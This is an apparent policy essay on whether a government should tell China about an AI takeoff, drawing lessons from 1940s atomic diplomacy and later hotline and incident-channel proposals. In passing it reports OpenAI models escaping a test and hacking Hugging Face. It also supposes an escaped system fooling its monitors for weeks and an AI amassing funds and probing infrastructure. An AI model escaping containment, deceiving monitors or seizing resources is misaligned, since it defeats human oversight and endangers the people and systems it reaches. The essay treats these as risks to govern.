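Chinese commentators may accept that the danger is real and still blame the United States for it. After OpenAI revealed that its models had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* on Qiushi's website, agreed that loss of control was a real risk but cited the incident as proof of where American laxity about safety leads. Washington could expect the same response to any public announcement of a takeoff, which is a good reason to begin in private.

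### Bohr's appeal in 1944

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the British and Americans had got with the bomb. He soon began pressing both governments to consult their allies about it. The Soviet Union was the main ally that had not been told. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his memorandum of July 3, 1944, in which he warned that a temporary advantage, however great, might matter less than "a perpetual menace to human security".

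Bohr wanted Moscow to learn that the project existed before the weapon was ready, so that talks about control could start before anyone had a bomb to threaten with. He did not propose sharing designs. He thought that trying to avert a common danger would give the allies a rare chance to overcome their differences. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr knew openness was out of character for the Soviet Union but still thought it essential to consult Moscow very early.

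Roosevelt and Churchill refused in September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, they rejected the idea of informing "the world" and insisted on the utmost secrecy. They agreed that their countries would keep developing the weapon together after Japan's defeat, and ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians.

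The two leaders gave no reasons, but the plan for postwar collaboration suggests that they wanted to keep the bomb as a British and American asset. They also rejected the idea of informing the world, which Bohr had not proposed. He had suggested a confidential approach to one ally.

Secrecy had kept the circle of advisers small. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and a friend of Bohr's, had raised postwar policy with the president. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, records in *Bush's Memo of Conference* (1944) that Roosevelt apparently professed not to know what Frankfurter was talking about. Bush thought Roosevelt had considered the matter "only part way through", according to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*. A president who told only a few trusted people about an AI takeoff would run the same risk of deciding before anyone had made the opposing case.

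### The Franck report and Potsdam

By June 1945 the atomic bomb was nearly ready, and scientists on the project were arguing about how the world should find out. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory expected that how the bomb was first revealed would have a great and "perhaps fateful" effect on trust between countries. They argued that a nation that secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly released it would struggle to persuade others that it wanted the weapon abolished. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of all the United Nations.

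Franck and colleagues also gave a reason for silence if agreement was impossible. They argued that the United States should then delay the start of an arms race and let other countries enter it on "guesswork", without proof that a bomb would work. They thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight or ten to draw level. Their advice to reveal or conceal the weapon therefore depended on the odds of a deal. A government facing an AI takeoff would also have to estimate those odds.

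Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and his advisers found the report unpersuasive, as Arms Control Wonk (2011) recounts. Their scientific panel, which included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. But the panel recommended telling the Soviet Union, France and China about the project before using the bomb, and asking them for ideas on how to cooperate. Stimson's committee then advised Truman to tell Stalin about the weapon if a suitable moment arose at the Potsdam conference, and to say he hoped they could discuss it later.

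Truman did only a small part of this. On July 24, 1945, he walked over to Stalin after a session at Potsdam and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force. He did not call it atomic or suggest talks. In Truman's recollection, Stalin said he was glad to hear it and hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan. Stalin's spies had already told him about the project.

News of the first successful test had changed the mood on the American side. According to Stimson's diary, reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Truman spoke of "an entirely new feeling of confidence". Churchill thought the president had become "a changed man" and was standing up to the Russians. In a paper he gave Truman on July 21, Stimson himself advised going slowly on any disclosure and using the American head start to press for political freedoms in Russia.

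Truman's remark to Stalin at Potsdam revealed that a secret existed and got nothing in return. A president who told Xi only that American laboratories had made "remarkable progress" would do much the same. American officials could later say they had informed Beijing, but the Chinese government would have learned mainly that they did not want to discuss the subject.

### Stimson changes his mind

Five weeks after Hiroshima, Stimson reversed his July advice and recommended that the United States approach Moscow directly, after discussion with Britain (Stimson, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, 1945). The United States would stop work on the bomb as a weapon if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It might also impound its existing bombs, provided that none of the three would use one unless all three governments agreed. The three would also share the civilian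 benefits of atomic energy.

Stimson had decided that any demand for political change inside Russia would cause resentment and achieve nothing. He also thought it mattered little whether the Soviets needed four years or twenty to build a bomb, compared with whether they would be willing partners when they had one. If the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he argued, the Soviets would grow more distrustful and work harder to catch up. Stimson admitted that his plan was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb slightly sooner, but he thought not approaching the Soviets was more dangerous.

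Stimson stressed above all that the offer had to come from the United States itself. He thought Moscow would not take a proposal from a group of small nations seriously, and that at a conference the offer would get lost in loose debate. Anyone deciding today between a private call to Beijing and a speech at the United Nations faces the same choice.

Truman asked his cabinet for its views on September 21. Patterson wrote in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* that he thoroughly agreed with Stimson. Others, led by Navy Secretary James Forrestal, doubted that Stalin would honour any bargain. In October Truman announced that America would keep the bomb's engineering secrets to itself. In November he and the British and Canadian prime ministers referred international control to the United Nations, the route Stimson had advised against.

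An arms race followed, as Bohr and Stimson had predicted, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, close to the earliest date Stimson had estimated. That does not prove an early approach would have worked, since Stalin could have accepted the offer, shut a few visible plants and gone on building in secret.

### Where the analogy fails

No government ever tried what Bohr suggested, so the atomic record contains arguments for early disclosure but no test of it. Stimson's proposal is an even weaker parallel to disclosing a hidden takeoff, because by September 1945 everyone knew that the bomb existed and worked.

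The circumstances were also more favorable in 1944. The United States and the Soviet Union were wartime allies, and Bohr hoped to build on that, but Washington and Beijing have no alliance. Stimson could think in terms of years, whereas a government facing an AI takeoff might have weeks.

Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, go further in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*. They warn that calling both nuclear technology and AI "disruptive" hides differences in how each works and spreads its effects. They also think a Cold War frame oversimplifies the world by leaving out everyone but the two main powers. A private understanding between Trump and Xi would do little about a company in a third country that was close behind.

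The case for telling the rival early is in one respect stronger for AI than it was for the bomb. A takeoff could harm China through an accident in a single American laboratory, before China had built anything comparable, so Beijing would have a reason to want the warning. Moscow had no such reason, because a bomb stays where its owners put it, and the perpetual menace Bohr described would arise only once other countries had bombs too.

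### Attaching an offer

A country that tells its rival about a breakthrough could also offer a mutual slowdown. The most ambitious current version of this idea is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's team. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) describe the scenario in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In it, the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on safety. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, finds the economic argument behind the scenario weak and wonders how much it drives the policy advice.

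In the autumn of 1945, Vannevar Bush drew up a plan for opening up atomic research in stages, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office. All countries would first admit foreign scientists to their laboratories. If that went well, they would exchange industrial knowledge and set up inspections. The last stage would be an agreement to use atomic energy only for peaceful purposes. Each side would risk little at any one step, but the plan depended on having years to complete them all.

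#### The Baruch Plan

The United States ended up making a less gradual offer. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under it, an international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, from uranium mines to processing plants, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator from punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

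The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within days that countries should ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks first. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and factories and forgo the bomb, while the Americans kept theirs until they were satisfied. The Americans would not disarm on a promise alone. In July, while the plan was still under discussion, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

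The quarrel over who should go first would return in a takeoff, and it would be worse. Washington would want inspectors in Chinese data centers before it slowed down, and Beijing would want the slowdown first. The American arsenal grew slowly in 1946, so a month of argument changed little. In a takeoff, the leading side would be further ahead after every month of talks, and its rival would soon suspect it of stalling.

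#### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a research program for a shield against nuclear missiles, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet leaders feared that the United States could strike first and then use the shield to stop whatever missiles they had left. Reagan said he would share the technology, and repeated the promise to Mikhail Gorbachev at their Reykjavik summit in October 1986.

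Gorbachev told Reagan that he could not take his offer seriously when the Americans would not even share equipment for oil drilling or dairies. Reagan seems to have meant what he said, but a later president could have withdrawn the offer, and the export restrictions were already in force. Xi could make the same objection about chips, because a promise to share a superhuman research system would be hard to believe from a government that had just tightened its limits on the hardware needed to run one.

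A smaller offer might work better. In 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles, after Gorbachev stopped making it conditional on limits to Reagan's planned missile shield. The treaty let inspectors from each country visit the other's missile sites and count the missiles. In an AI takeoff, the leading state could offer things it can deliver at once, such as a new medicine, a fix for a software flaw or a visit to the laboratory.

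#### When an offer sounds like an ultimatum

One objection is that even a generous proposal from a government far ahead in AI contains a threat. If Beijing declines a mutual slowdown, the American takeoff continues and Beijing ends up weaker. Careful wording cannot remove the threat, because Chinese leaders would see it for themselves. Stimson worried for the same reason about negotiating with the Soviets while the United States visibly held the atomic bomb.

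The leading government could still reduce the threat. It could give the news without conditions, invite the rival to propose terms, and leave out unrelated demands on trade or Taiwan, as Stimson dropped his demands about Soviet politics. Most usefully, it could halt its own takeoff for a short, fixed period while the two sides talk. A government with an eight-month lead that stopped for three weeks would lose less than a tenth of that lead, even if its rival used every day to catch up. The rival would need some way to confirm the halt, because otherwise it would have only the government's word.

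An offer to halt might sound less threatening coming from Beijing, because the United States has many more chips and could hope to catch up. For the same reason, China would have more to lose by halting. In either country, the leader would have to make sure the company would comply before calling the other government, because if the rival found the machines still running, it would conclude that the leader's government had lied.

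## The case for saying nothing and using the lead

People who favor silence usually want time to make the system safe, as do people who favor disclosure. They think the leading state's lead already gives it that time, and that telling the rival would shorten it.

Using a lead to make time for safety work is attractive because it requires no treaty or inspectors, and Washington doesn't have to trust Beijing. As a hypothetical example, suppose the leader is eight months ahead and plans to spend six of them on safety work, such as testing whether its new models deceive their developers. If the rival keeps its present pace, the leader finishes with two months to spare. If news of the breakthrough makes the rival work a third faster, the rival closes the gap in six months, leaving the leader no time to spare.

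Disclosure might also have worse consequences than prompting China to speed up its own work. Chinese spies would learn which company to steal from, and Beijing might demand a share of the system or try to sabotage it.

### Aschenbrenner's argument of 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He began with the 1991 Gulf War, in which the American-led coalition beat an Iraqi army of about its own size in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive, and in a fast takeoff a few months might be enough. He even expected the leader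 to be able to find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

His safety plan depended on the same lead. He thought developers might have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of their computing power from making models smarter to making them trustworthy. A country two years ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do either, but one only two months ahead would have to race through the most dangerous period.

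He called the idea of a treaty fanciful. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argued, because each side kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building more. With AI, a few months of secret work might be decisive, so each government would be tempted to cheat and would expect the other to. He also feared what Beijing would do if it made the breakthrough first. Past dictators depended on soldiers and police who might turn on them. Robot forces built to obey would remove that danger and could make a dictatorship permanent. He admitted he did not know what China's leaders intended.

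Aschenbrenner did want to make Beijing an offer eventually. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits, in return for Chinese acceptance of limits on dangerous uses. His disagreement with people who think like Bohr is therefore partly about timing, since they would talk while Beijing still had choices rather than wait until it had no chance of winning. The weakness of his plan is that just before the offer, Beijing can see that it is losing and can still do something about it. He recognized this danger, writing that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous.

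Several of Aschenbrenner's assumptions no longer hold. He expected electricity to limit the largest training runs more than chips, and thought China might outbuild the United States, but chips have turned out to be the tighter limit. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a projection that Huawei's output of computing power will fall to 2 percent of Nvidia's next year. Aschenbrenner also wrote about what would happen once the Communist Party recognized the importance of advanced AI, and Qing Yuan's essay in Qiushi suggests that it has. Most importantly, the United States does not have the two-year lead. The best released Chinese models are only months behind, which by his own reasoning leaves little room for caution.

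### Anthropic's version

A paper Anthropic published on May 14, 2026, tries to show how the United States could get the missing lead. The company recommends tighter chip controls and action against distillation, in which a laboratory opens thousands of fake accounts, collects an American model's answers and trains its own model on them. Anthropic thinks democracies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months with both measures.

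The paper warns against a close race for much the same reason as Aschenbrenner. It argues that companies would test less before releasing models and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also questions whether Chinese laboratories would be careful. Only three of the 13 leading ones had published any safety test results by 2025. When an American government center tested models using a common trick for getting around safeguards, one from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

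Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts about safety, but it thinks they go best when the American lead is large. A president who accepted this would delay talks about a takeoff until the lead had grown, which might take only weeks during a takeoff. Anthropic competes with Chinese laboratories and would profit from the controls it recommends, so it is hardly neutral. Even so, it has also said that the world should be able to slow or temporarily halt the most advanced AI work, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

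The paper supports silence less than it first seems to. If the American lead rests mostly on chips, a phone call to Beijing does not give it away, and a president could enforce every export control while telling Xi that a takeoff had begun. The limits of distillation, however, do support silence. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so if a company ran its takeoff on unreleased models, its rivals would have to steal the model or rediscover the method.

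### Trump on winning

On September 13, 2026, President Trump told reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, that the United States was ahead of China in AI and that he wanted to stay ahead because "whoever wins AI wins". A day earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

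At the United Nations on September 22, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI, according to *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech* (Revell, 2026). *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also claimed a large lead over China. Amodei and Altman were on their way to the UN to ask for the oversight he was rejecting, according to *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026).

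Trump's tone has varied since. Reuters published *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) on November 9. Ten days later, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he said that the technology had "some bad elements" that needed careful managing, but that he opposed anything that would "control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). "SI" has been the official American name for AI since an order of September 29, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

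All of these remarks were about regulation, and Trump has not said what he would do if he learned of a takeoff. But they differ from Aschenbrenner's argument. Aschenbrenner values the lead because the leader can use some of it to slow down and work on safety. Trump said in Ireland that winning would itself help with the risks, which leaves no obvious reason to slow down. A president who said nothing and continued at full speed would give up the help a rival might offer without gaining the pause that silence was supposed to allow.

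### What each part of a message would give away

In a 2011 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The harm can come from detailed data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, from a bare idea, or from drawing attention to something already public. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, an ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in a memo that al-Qaeda had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

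Bostrom catalogued ways that knowledge can cause harm, but ignorance can cause harm too. A president can usefully ask which parts of a message are dangerous, because a call to Beijing could include some parts and leave out others.

Disclosure would tell Chinese leaders that a takeoff has happened, which could justify a crash program even if they learned nothing about the method. Suppose they give such a program a 20 percent chance of working. It makes sense only if success would be worth more than five times the cost. If they learn that the Americans have succeeded, they might raise their estimate to 80 percent, and success would have to be worth only more than 1.25 times the cost.

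The Soviet bomb offers some evidence for this. Stalin's spies had reported on the American project for years, yet he set up a crash program under Lavrenty Beria only on August 20, 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. The bombing proved that the weapon worked, but it also showed that the Americans would use it, and the end of the war had freed people and money, so the proof alone may not fully explain the timing.

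Less of this is secret with AI, because companies discuss automated research openly and the Communist Party's own journal writes about intelligence explosions. But Beijing would not know that an intelligence explosion had started, using chips and methods that exist today, and that is still worth hiding. If a Chinese project succeeded, its government would have even more to hide, because the success would prove that a takeoff is possible with far fewer chips.

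A rival that knows how fast the takeoff is going can estimate how long it has before it falls hopelessly behind. If it has two years, its leaders have time to think, but if it has two months, its generals will want to act now. The figure may also be wrong. METR's estimate for Anthropic covered a wide range, and a rival who heard only the top of it might panic needlessly. But Chinese leaders who knew about a takeoff and had no figure would have to guess, and fear would push their guess upward. Once a government has disclosed the takeoff, giving an honest range is probably safer than giving no figure.

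Revealing how the breakthrough was achieved is the clearest hazard. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs and may lack only a handful of ideas about how to design and scale a model, which somebody could explain in a one-hour call. This is his answer to the common objection that stolen methods are useless without the know-how of the people who developed them. If an official even remarked that the gain had come from a new training method and hardly at all from extra chips, Chinese researchers would know where to look. A list of failed approaches would also save them months.

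A president could follow Bohr's approach and reveal the project but not the designs. That limit would be hard to keep in a long conversation, because Chinese experts would ask how the Americans knew the speedup was real, and a convincing answer might reveal part of the method.

Disclosing what went wrong in an accident can also be dangerous. If the United States lists the software flaws that an escaped system exploited, others could exploit them until they are fixed. If it admits that the system fooled its monitors for three weeks, Beijing would learn how capable the system was. But withholding this information can also hurt the United States. If China is a few months behind and using similar methods, it may soon have the same accident, and an escaped Chinese system could reach American networks. Protecting the lead is little reason to withhold a warning that would help China avoid a disaster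 without helping it build anything.

### What the lead would be for

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what a country would do after reaching AGI a year before China. It could hack Chinese AI programs, ask the UN to approve air strikes on them, or buy Beijing off by licensing it the technology. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of extraordinary growth while China caught up. Gwern suspects that governments would avoid the drastic options and settle for an easier stopgap. He writes that asking the AI for a plan would not help if its owners had already refused to carry out the only plans that could work.

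His example is the Manhattan Project. Its leaders continued after it was clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, and they had no plan for what came next. The mathematician John von Neumann favored bombing Moscow at once, which might at least have preserved the American monopoly, but no president would have done it. The monopoly lasted four years and did not prevent the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948.

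Aschenbrenner proposes using the lead first to work on safety and then to bargain from strength. Safety work is the better use, because it does not require the leader to coerce anybody. But it requires deciding before the takeoff how many months to spend and on what, because otherwise the company will always have a reason to finish one more model first. A paper from the research organization RAND, which Clark describes in *Import AI 473*, recommends that the United States take steps now to keep its options open, because nobody knows which course will turn out best. That is sensible advice for an uncertain government, but it postpones answering Gwern's question.

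A related objection is that one country's dominance would not last, or would be dangerous while it did. Other states tend to band together against a power that threatens to outgrow them. If AI improves without a sudden jump, a rival a year behind will soon have most of the same abilities, and the leader could stay ahead only by force. Superior technology has also not always won limited wars. The United States had far better weapons than the Taliban, but the Taliban retook Afghanistan in 2021 as American forces withdrew.

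Supporters of silence reply that superintelligence would be a much larger advantage than better aircraft, enough to disarm a nuclear power. They may be right, but the leader would have to be nearly certain of that. China has at least 600 warheads by recent estimates, so a surprise attack that destroyed 95 percent of them would leave at least 30. Anthropic also expects the competition to continue indefinitely. If so, the leading state will have to live for decades with a rival that knows it hid the breakthrough.

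### The cost at home and among allies

A government cannot easily hide a takeoff from Beijing while telling its own legislators, allies and scientists about it. During the Second World War, Harry Truman led a Senate committee that investigated military spending. When the committee came across a huge unexplained plant in 1943, Secretary of War Stimson asked Truman to leave it alone, and he did. Truman got his first full briefing on the atomic bomb in late April 1945, two weeks after he became president and less than four months before Hiroshima.

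Congress would be harder to put off today. Trump's party lost both the House and the Senate in November (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026), so Democrats will be able to subpoena the AI companies from January 2027. A president can limit briefings on covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and might try something similar here. That would give him a few critics, but all eight would have to keep the subject secret from the colleagues who write the laws and budgets.

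The allies matter because much of the American lead depends on them. Anthropic credits the lead partly to companies in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which make advanced chips or the machines and parts needed to produce them. Those countries' governments also help to enforce the export controls. If they learned from a newspaper that Washington had concealed a takeoff, they might wonder whether the controls had purposes that Washington hadn't told them about.

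Secrecy also weakens the safety work that is supposed to justify it. The company's researchers have careers and shares that depend on the project, and after months on a system they may miss a flaw that an outsider would spot. METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests a compromise in which outside experts see material that the public does not. A president could bring in a similar group under an oath of secrecy. But each addition makes a leak more likely, and many of those who already know may not want to keep quiet. According to Import AI, about 1,337 people, including senior staff at the major Western laboratories, have signed a statement asking the US government to help pace AI progress.

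### Partial silence

A government can keep a secret without lying about it. Under partial silence, it doesn't tell Beijing about the takeoff but doesn't deny it either. If the Chinese ambassador asks, officials reply that they never discuss unreleased models.

A denial does much more damage than silence if the truth comes out. In May 1960 the American government said that a research aircraft had strayed while studying the weather. It was a U-2 spy plane, and Nikita Khrushchev soon revealed that he had the wreckage and had captured the pilot alive. A summit in Paris collapsed later that month. A president who had refused to comment on a takeoff could still tell Xi afterwards that the system was no threat to China, but one who had denied that the system existed would have trouble getting him to believe that or any other assurance.

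Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Since the 1960s, it has said only that it will not be the first to introduce them to the Middle East. Its neighbors assume that the weapons exist, but without an announcement they have been under less pressure to respond. Xi might also prefer a strong suspicion to an official admission that would force him to act. The comparison weakens over time, because Israel's arsenal changed slowly, while an AI takeoff would make the suspicion more urgent every week.

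Refusing to comment works best as a habit. For decades the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny whether its ships carried nuclear weapons, so a refusal revealed nothing about a particular ship. But in 1985 New Zealand turned away an American destroyer because of the policy, and Washington eventually suspended its defense commitments to its ally. For AI, officials would have to start refusing questions about internal models now, while there is nothing to hide, because a sudden "no comment" would come close to confirming a breakthrough. Trump's habit of boasting about the American lead may hide a takeoff almost as well, since a true claim would sound like all the others. But the boasting would also make a sincere reassurance harder to recognize.

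Bessent has said Washington wants the AI incident channel to make the two countries more transparent with each other, and Beijing could fairly say that months of evasion violated the spirit of that aim. The risk is smaller if officials write down beforehand what would end the silence. Their list might include the system escaping, a decision to give it to the armed forces, or a direct question from Xi to the president. Without such a list, the silence will tend to continue by default, because each additional week gives officials more to explain.

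## The case for reporting only accidents and dangers

A government can keep quiet about how capable its AI has become and still warn its rival when something goes wrong. Its incident notifications would cover only malfunctions, thefts and loss of control. Most published designs for an AI channel take this middle position, as does the incident channel the two governments agreed on in September 2026.

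Both countries gain from a warning about an AI accident, even if they trust each other very little. The receiving country can protect its networks, and the sender lowers the risk that its accident will look like an attack. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* that governments will find it harder to tell a malfunction from deliberate hostility as AI systems become more autonomous. The other country can also help. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

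Experience with Beijing is another reason to ask for little. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, the former American diplomat Jay Kimmel describes polling seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China (Kimmel). Of twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue, they gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix flaws in open-source software. Six experts from unofficial dialogues were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Both groups are tiny, but only the officials had tried to get China to sign agreements.

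### A civilian channel for AI accidents

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has published the most developed design. Elmgren and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, set out provisional recommendations after Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. (Elmgren was one of the three researchers who had travelled to China that April to talk about loss of control.)

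They define an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused. The event must also endanger human life or property, and the danger must call for "an urgent large-scale response". Their examples are an autonomous system that malfunctions, a model that criminals have stolen and spread across global networks, and a compromised system that attacks power grids or hospitals in several countries. They exclude slow problems, such as a gradual decline in a model's performance.

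The channel would carry technical facts about such events and little else. Officials would not use it to assign blame, trade intelligence or argue about AI policy, and they would use other channels to deal with attacks by either state. Participation would be voluntary. Elmgren and Koh also want officials to exchange routine messages outside emergencies, so that the people at each end know one another and notice if the equipment or procedure has stopped working.

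The existing lines between the two capitals would work poorly. A call on the Defense Telephone Link, which connects the two militaries, requires 48 hours' notice, and the person who answers may know nothing about AI. China has also left calls on these lines unanswered during political disputes. Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian hosts because they expect worsening relations to disrupt military contacts first.

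For the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, with technical help from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests models from the major laboratories before release. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates AI and reviews model safety. The Cyberspace Administration could also lead, since it has technical staff and is close to the political leadership. It is both a Party organ and a state body, and they would have it take part in its state role.

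The existing dialogue is arranged differently. Treasury Secretary Bessent runs the American side, and the Cyberspace Administration was only one of several supporting agencies in the earlier round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Under either host, the leaders' approval would still produce what Asia Society calls "a channel rather than a process" unless some agency can evaluate models, set thresholds and order a response. In Washington, CAISI comes closest to being such an agency, but its agreements with the companies cover models headed for release, not internal ones.

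Three tiers would govern when officials use the channel and how they handle each case. They draw on distinctions in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the leading American AI companies. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings before any incident. Incident reporting is formal notice that a particular event has crossed a threshold. Incident response is containing the event while it is still happening. The three need different people and very different speeds, and the Forum warns that a government able to receive reports may still be unable to act on them.

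A government can only use the channel to report what it knows. As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Elmgren and Koh concede that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both the United States and China, but they would rather start on the channel now than wait for that reporting to mature. That seems right, though until it does, the American duty officer might learn of an American accident from the news.

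They also expect Washington to worry that Beijing will demand concessions for taking part. They argue that neither government will withhold cooperation to win concessions if both see roughly equal risk and benefit. Both may well see the risk of escaped agents or stolen models that way. A takeoff in one country would upset that balance, since only that country would be getting stronger.

### Regular meetings between emergencies

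A second IAPS proposal, Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, calls for meetings instead of messages. It recommends a permanent forum to agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information routinely, set up notification procedures, and review incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would sit above subgroups that include technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both the civilian and the military side.

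Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. They conclude that such talks survive when they are regular and narrow and both sides see some use in them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in April 2024. If an AI forum stopped meeting for twenty months, an entire takeoff could happen in that time. Still, officers on both sides knew what the maritime talks were for and could restart them without negotiating a new agreement.

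Of the two IAPS ideas, the forum would do more to prepare for a takeoff. The channel depends on a definition of "incident" that the governments have not agreed on, and the forum could write one. Its review of past incidents would also give each side a chance to check whether the other told the truth. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests starting with a technical briefing for Chinese officials on the Hugging Face attack, with time for their questions.

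### A hotline and a 48-hour deadline

Christian Ruhl, who manages a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, proposed an AI hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024), two years before IAPS did. The hotline would cover both military and civilian systems, and could be a new line or an agreement to discuss AI on the existing ones. In one of his examples, an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, and the navy wants to tell the Chinese military that whatever the drone does next is unintended. In another, a third country's AI starts amassing money on the stock markets and probing critical infrastructure, and China calls Washington with minutes to spare.

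Ruhl also wants each government to give notice of major training runs and new AI-enabled weapons. Neither is an accident, so his plan goes well beyond the IAPS channel. When he wrote, Biden's executive order required American companies to report large training runs to the US government. Trump has since revoked the order, so Washington no longer receives these reports and can't promise to pass the information on to Beijing.

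A short undated paper, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes numerical thresholds for reporting instead of relying on judgment. Governments would report an AI failure that killed or seriously harmed more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or disrupted critical infrastructure for over an hour. They would have 48 hours to send a summary describing the failure, the damage it had done, and whether it was contained. The summary would also include a "model card", the standard fact sheet on what a model is and can do.

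Numbers are easy to check afterwards, so a government that stayed silent would have trouble denying that it should have reported. But $200,000 is a small loss for a large company, and a faulty customer-service system could cause a loss that size in an afternoon. Officials who received dozens of such reports a week might only skim an important one. All three triggers also measure damage already done, so an escaped system that had not yet hurt anyone would not meet any of them, however dangerous it was.

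The Frontier Model Forum cautions that short deadlines produce unreliable reports if they are set as though the cause were already known. But two days is too long to wait when the report concerns a runaway system. A sensible rule would require a first message within an hour or two, covering little more than what had happened and what to block, and leave the explanation for later.

### What the nuclear agreements required

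The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. Each also had to notify the other if warning systems detected unidentified objects, or if someone seemed to be interfering with those systems. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless or destroy it. Urgent messages would go over the hotline the two countries had set up in 1963.

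Two other clauses did not concern accidents. One required each country to announce planned launches of missiles that would travel beyond its territory toward the other, and the second let either side ask the other for information about any unexplained nuclear incident. So the negotiators already understood that a rival might panic over an event that was going to plan. Ruhl bases his training-run notice on the launch clause.

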